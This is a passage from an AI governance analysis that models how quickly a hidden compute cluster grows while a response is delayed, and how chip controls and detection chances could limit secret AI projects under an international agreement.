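A late response matters more if the actor is growing. Suppose an outsider recognizes a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100e that doubles every three months, but nobody acts for a year. Its size will then be:

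size at the time of action = size when recognized × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

1,000 × 2^(12 ÷ 3) = 16,000 H100e

When the outsider recognized the cluster, it drew about as much power as a large hospital. After ten months it would pass 10,000 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can find most undisguised sites above that size.

Archegos's bets grew about that fast, roughly 16-fold in a year. Chips are harder to get than swaps, and another 15,000 H100s would cost almost $470 million. OpenAI's computing capacity has doubled about every six months, which may be a more realistic upper limit on how fast a secret project could grow.

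| Delay before action | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2,000 H100e | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| 12 months | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 24 months | 256,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 |

A faster response therefore helps most against a fast-growing actor. Cutting the delay from twelve months to six reduces the cluster's final size by three-quarters if it doubles every three months, but by less than a third if it doubles every year.

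A growing cluster needs more purchases, power and staff, which could lead someone to notice it sooner or give officials enough evidence to act. How much this helps depends on how visible the cluster is at the start. Suppose a cluster starts at 1,000 H100e and doubles every three months, and observers have a 1% chance per month of noticing it at first, which doubles whenever the cluster does. The cluster has a 63% chance of reaching 16,000 H100e unnoticed after a year, but only a 12% chance of reaching 64,000 unnoticed six months later. If the monthly chance starts at 5% instead, the cluster has only a 7% chance of reaching 16,000 unnoticed. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how growth can eventually expose an actor too late.

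An owner can also grow by adding sites instead of enlarging one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a site with 5,000 H100s would need about 6 MW, which is probably too little for power use to reveal a secret data center. Four such sites would hold more than 16,000 H100e, but the owner would still have to buy all the chips.

Control over new chips could stop secret clusters from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, searchers only have to find the chips that were already hidden when an agreement began. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100e would then still be that size when they found it, however long that took.
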